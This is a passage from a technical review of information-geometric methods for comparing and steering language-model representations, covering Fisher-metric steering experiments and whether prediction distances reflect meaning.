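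Picozzi used this distance to compare ten language models of different designs, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he computed the distance between its predictions for every pair of texts in a shared set, then checked whether the distances from different models put the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.88. With distances between internal vectors, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last. Unlike the linear identifiability theorem, this comparison doesn't require the models to share a vocabulary. But the models were all trained to predict similar text, so we should expect their predictions to agree. Picozzi derives a version of this agreement from how well the models predict.

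### Steering with the least disturbance

Park, Choe and Veitch, with Todd Nief, switched to the Fisher metric in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026). They object that their earlier method controls log-ratios, while probabilities also depend on all the other logits. Their new method, *dual steering*, raises a probe's score while changing the next-token distribution as little as possible.

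They prove that the best solution adds a multiple of the probe's weights w to the average unembedding ḡ rather than to the text's embedding. Since a small displacement u of the embedding changes ḡ by Fu, each small step is proportional to F⁻¹w. Like C⁻¹ in the causal inner product, F⁻¹ turns a readout into a displacement, but F differs between texts and changes as the embedding moves.

Without "reine", for example, the least disruptive way to raise the log-ratio of queen to king by 1 is the displacement (1, 0.5) at the zero vector and roughly (1, 0.88) after the story. The second displacement raises "queen" and "roi" almost equally relative to "king", because those two words have 91% of the probability after the story and taking some from "king" disturbs the distribution least. "Least disturbance" also has more than one meaning, since an analyst who wanted to keep the log-ratio of roi to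 king fixed would have chosen (1, 0).

The researchers tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with verb forms and English–French pairs, and on an image–text model. They compared it with adding the same probe directly to the embedding, at equal probabilities of the target concept. For a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", steering towards third-person verbs should move probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Direct addition put much of it on "to" along the way, while dual steering mostly moved it between the verb forms. In their plots, dual steering disturbed unrelated words less across the tested concepts, although direct addition sometimes did nearly as well. The theorem about unrelated words assumes that the probe's score determines the probability of the concept, but the researchers found that it didn't.

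Steering usually happens in earlier layers, where F alone is not enough. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use G = JᵀFJ, where the matrix J maps a small change at the earlier layer to the resulting change in the final embedding. They steered three verb forms in three models, then repeated the procedure with the identity matrix in place of G. The table compares the KL divergence each version caused among unrelated words when both had changed the verb form equally.

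| Model | Layers | Median ratio, identity to Fisher | Cases in which Fisher did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Early to late | 1.30 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | Early and middle | 1.79 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | Early and middle | 2.45 | 87% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted that the advantage would shrink wherever G weights directions more evenly. It was no longer statistically significant at the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models.

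The comparison isolates the metric well, but it is weaker evidence about concepts than it seems, because Fisher steering minimises an approximation to the KL divergence and the experiment scores it by a KL divergence. Wang and colleagues prove that, for small steps, using the identity matrix instead can never give a smaller total change in the output. Beyond this proof, the experiment shows that the advantage persists for larger steps and extends to the unrelated words. Picozzi's tests on 11 models have the same limitation. He predicted how much more disturbance ordinary steering would cause than Fisher steering, and the median ratio of the measured to the predicted value was 0.967, which confirms the approximation.

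A reward that isn't used to define the metric is a more independent test. Entesari and colleagues searched for steering vectors that would raise a separate reward model's scores for a 1.2-billion-parameter model's replies, and tried several penalties on the size of the vectors.

| Method | Average reward | Change in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered replies | 8.89 | – |
| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
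| Steering, squared length under the dot product | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Steering, estimated KL divergence | 8.49 | 120 |
| Steering, Fisher metric | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The Fisher penalty gave the highest reward and much less change than steering without a penalty. The dot product's poor result is harder to interpret, because steering with that penalty barely changed the predictions. A weaker penalty might have done better, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the full trade-off. The results cover 100 prompts, and the reward model that guided the search also scored the replies.

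In practice, these methods also reintroduce the dot product. When a few tokens have nearly all the probability, F is close to zero in most directions and F⁻¹ is unstable, so dual steering uses (F + αI)⁻¹w with a small α. FishBack makes a similar correction to G. After the story, with α = 0.1, a step that raises the log-ratio of queen to king by 1 leaves the log-ratio of roi to king unchanged in the first small model but raises it by 0.34 in the second. With α = 0.005, the value used for Gemma, the side effect is only about 0.02, but it would grow as the probabilities became more concentrated. Picozzi confirmed the problem in real networks, where the steering direction stayed the same when the added matrix changed along with the coordinates but changed substantially when he reset it to the identity. Adding the identity does no harm where normalisation allows only rotations.

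### Similar predictions and similar meanings

Of the metrics considered here, the Fisher metric has the best claim to follow from the model's outputs. It needs no sample of texts when applied to one text at a time, and Chentsov's theorem rules out the alternatives. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls it "more semantically meaningful" than the ordinary metric, on the grounds that nearby vectors can produce very different predictions.

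The distance between the next-word predictions for two texts doesn't reliably measure how much the texts differ in meaning. If one text almost always continues with "big" and another with "large", their predictions are far apart, although the words mean nearly the same. Conversely, a sentence about tax and a sentence about whales may both continue with "the", which puts their predictions close together.

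The lengths of concept directions have the same problem. After a text with the embedding (10, 1), feminine words have 99.995% of the probability, and the gender displacement has a squared length of only 0.00005. The length is small because a further step towards feminine words would hardly change the next word, but that is a poor reason to conclude that gender matters less in a text where it is already clear. Gender may also affect later words, and the Fisher metric for the next token doesn't measure that effect.

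Picozzi compared distances between predictions with distances from a separate model trained to represent the meaning of sentences. Even averaged over language models, the agreement reached only 0.44, on prompts where the next word answered a factual question, and fell to 0.23 after he controlled for surface features of the text. So predictions carry some information about meaning, mostly when the next word depends on it. Cosine distances between last-layer vectors also carry some. Averaged over two language models, their rank agreement with distances in a vision model trained without any language was 0.39. A metric can therefore be informative about meaning without being determined by the outputs, though the two figures come from different comparisons and don't show which metric is better.
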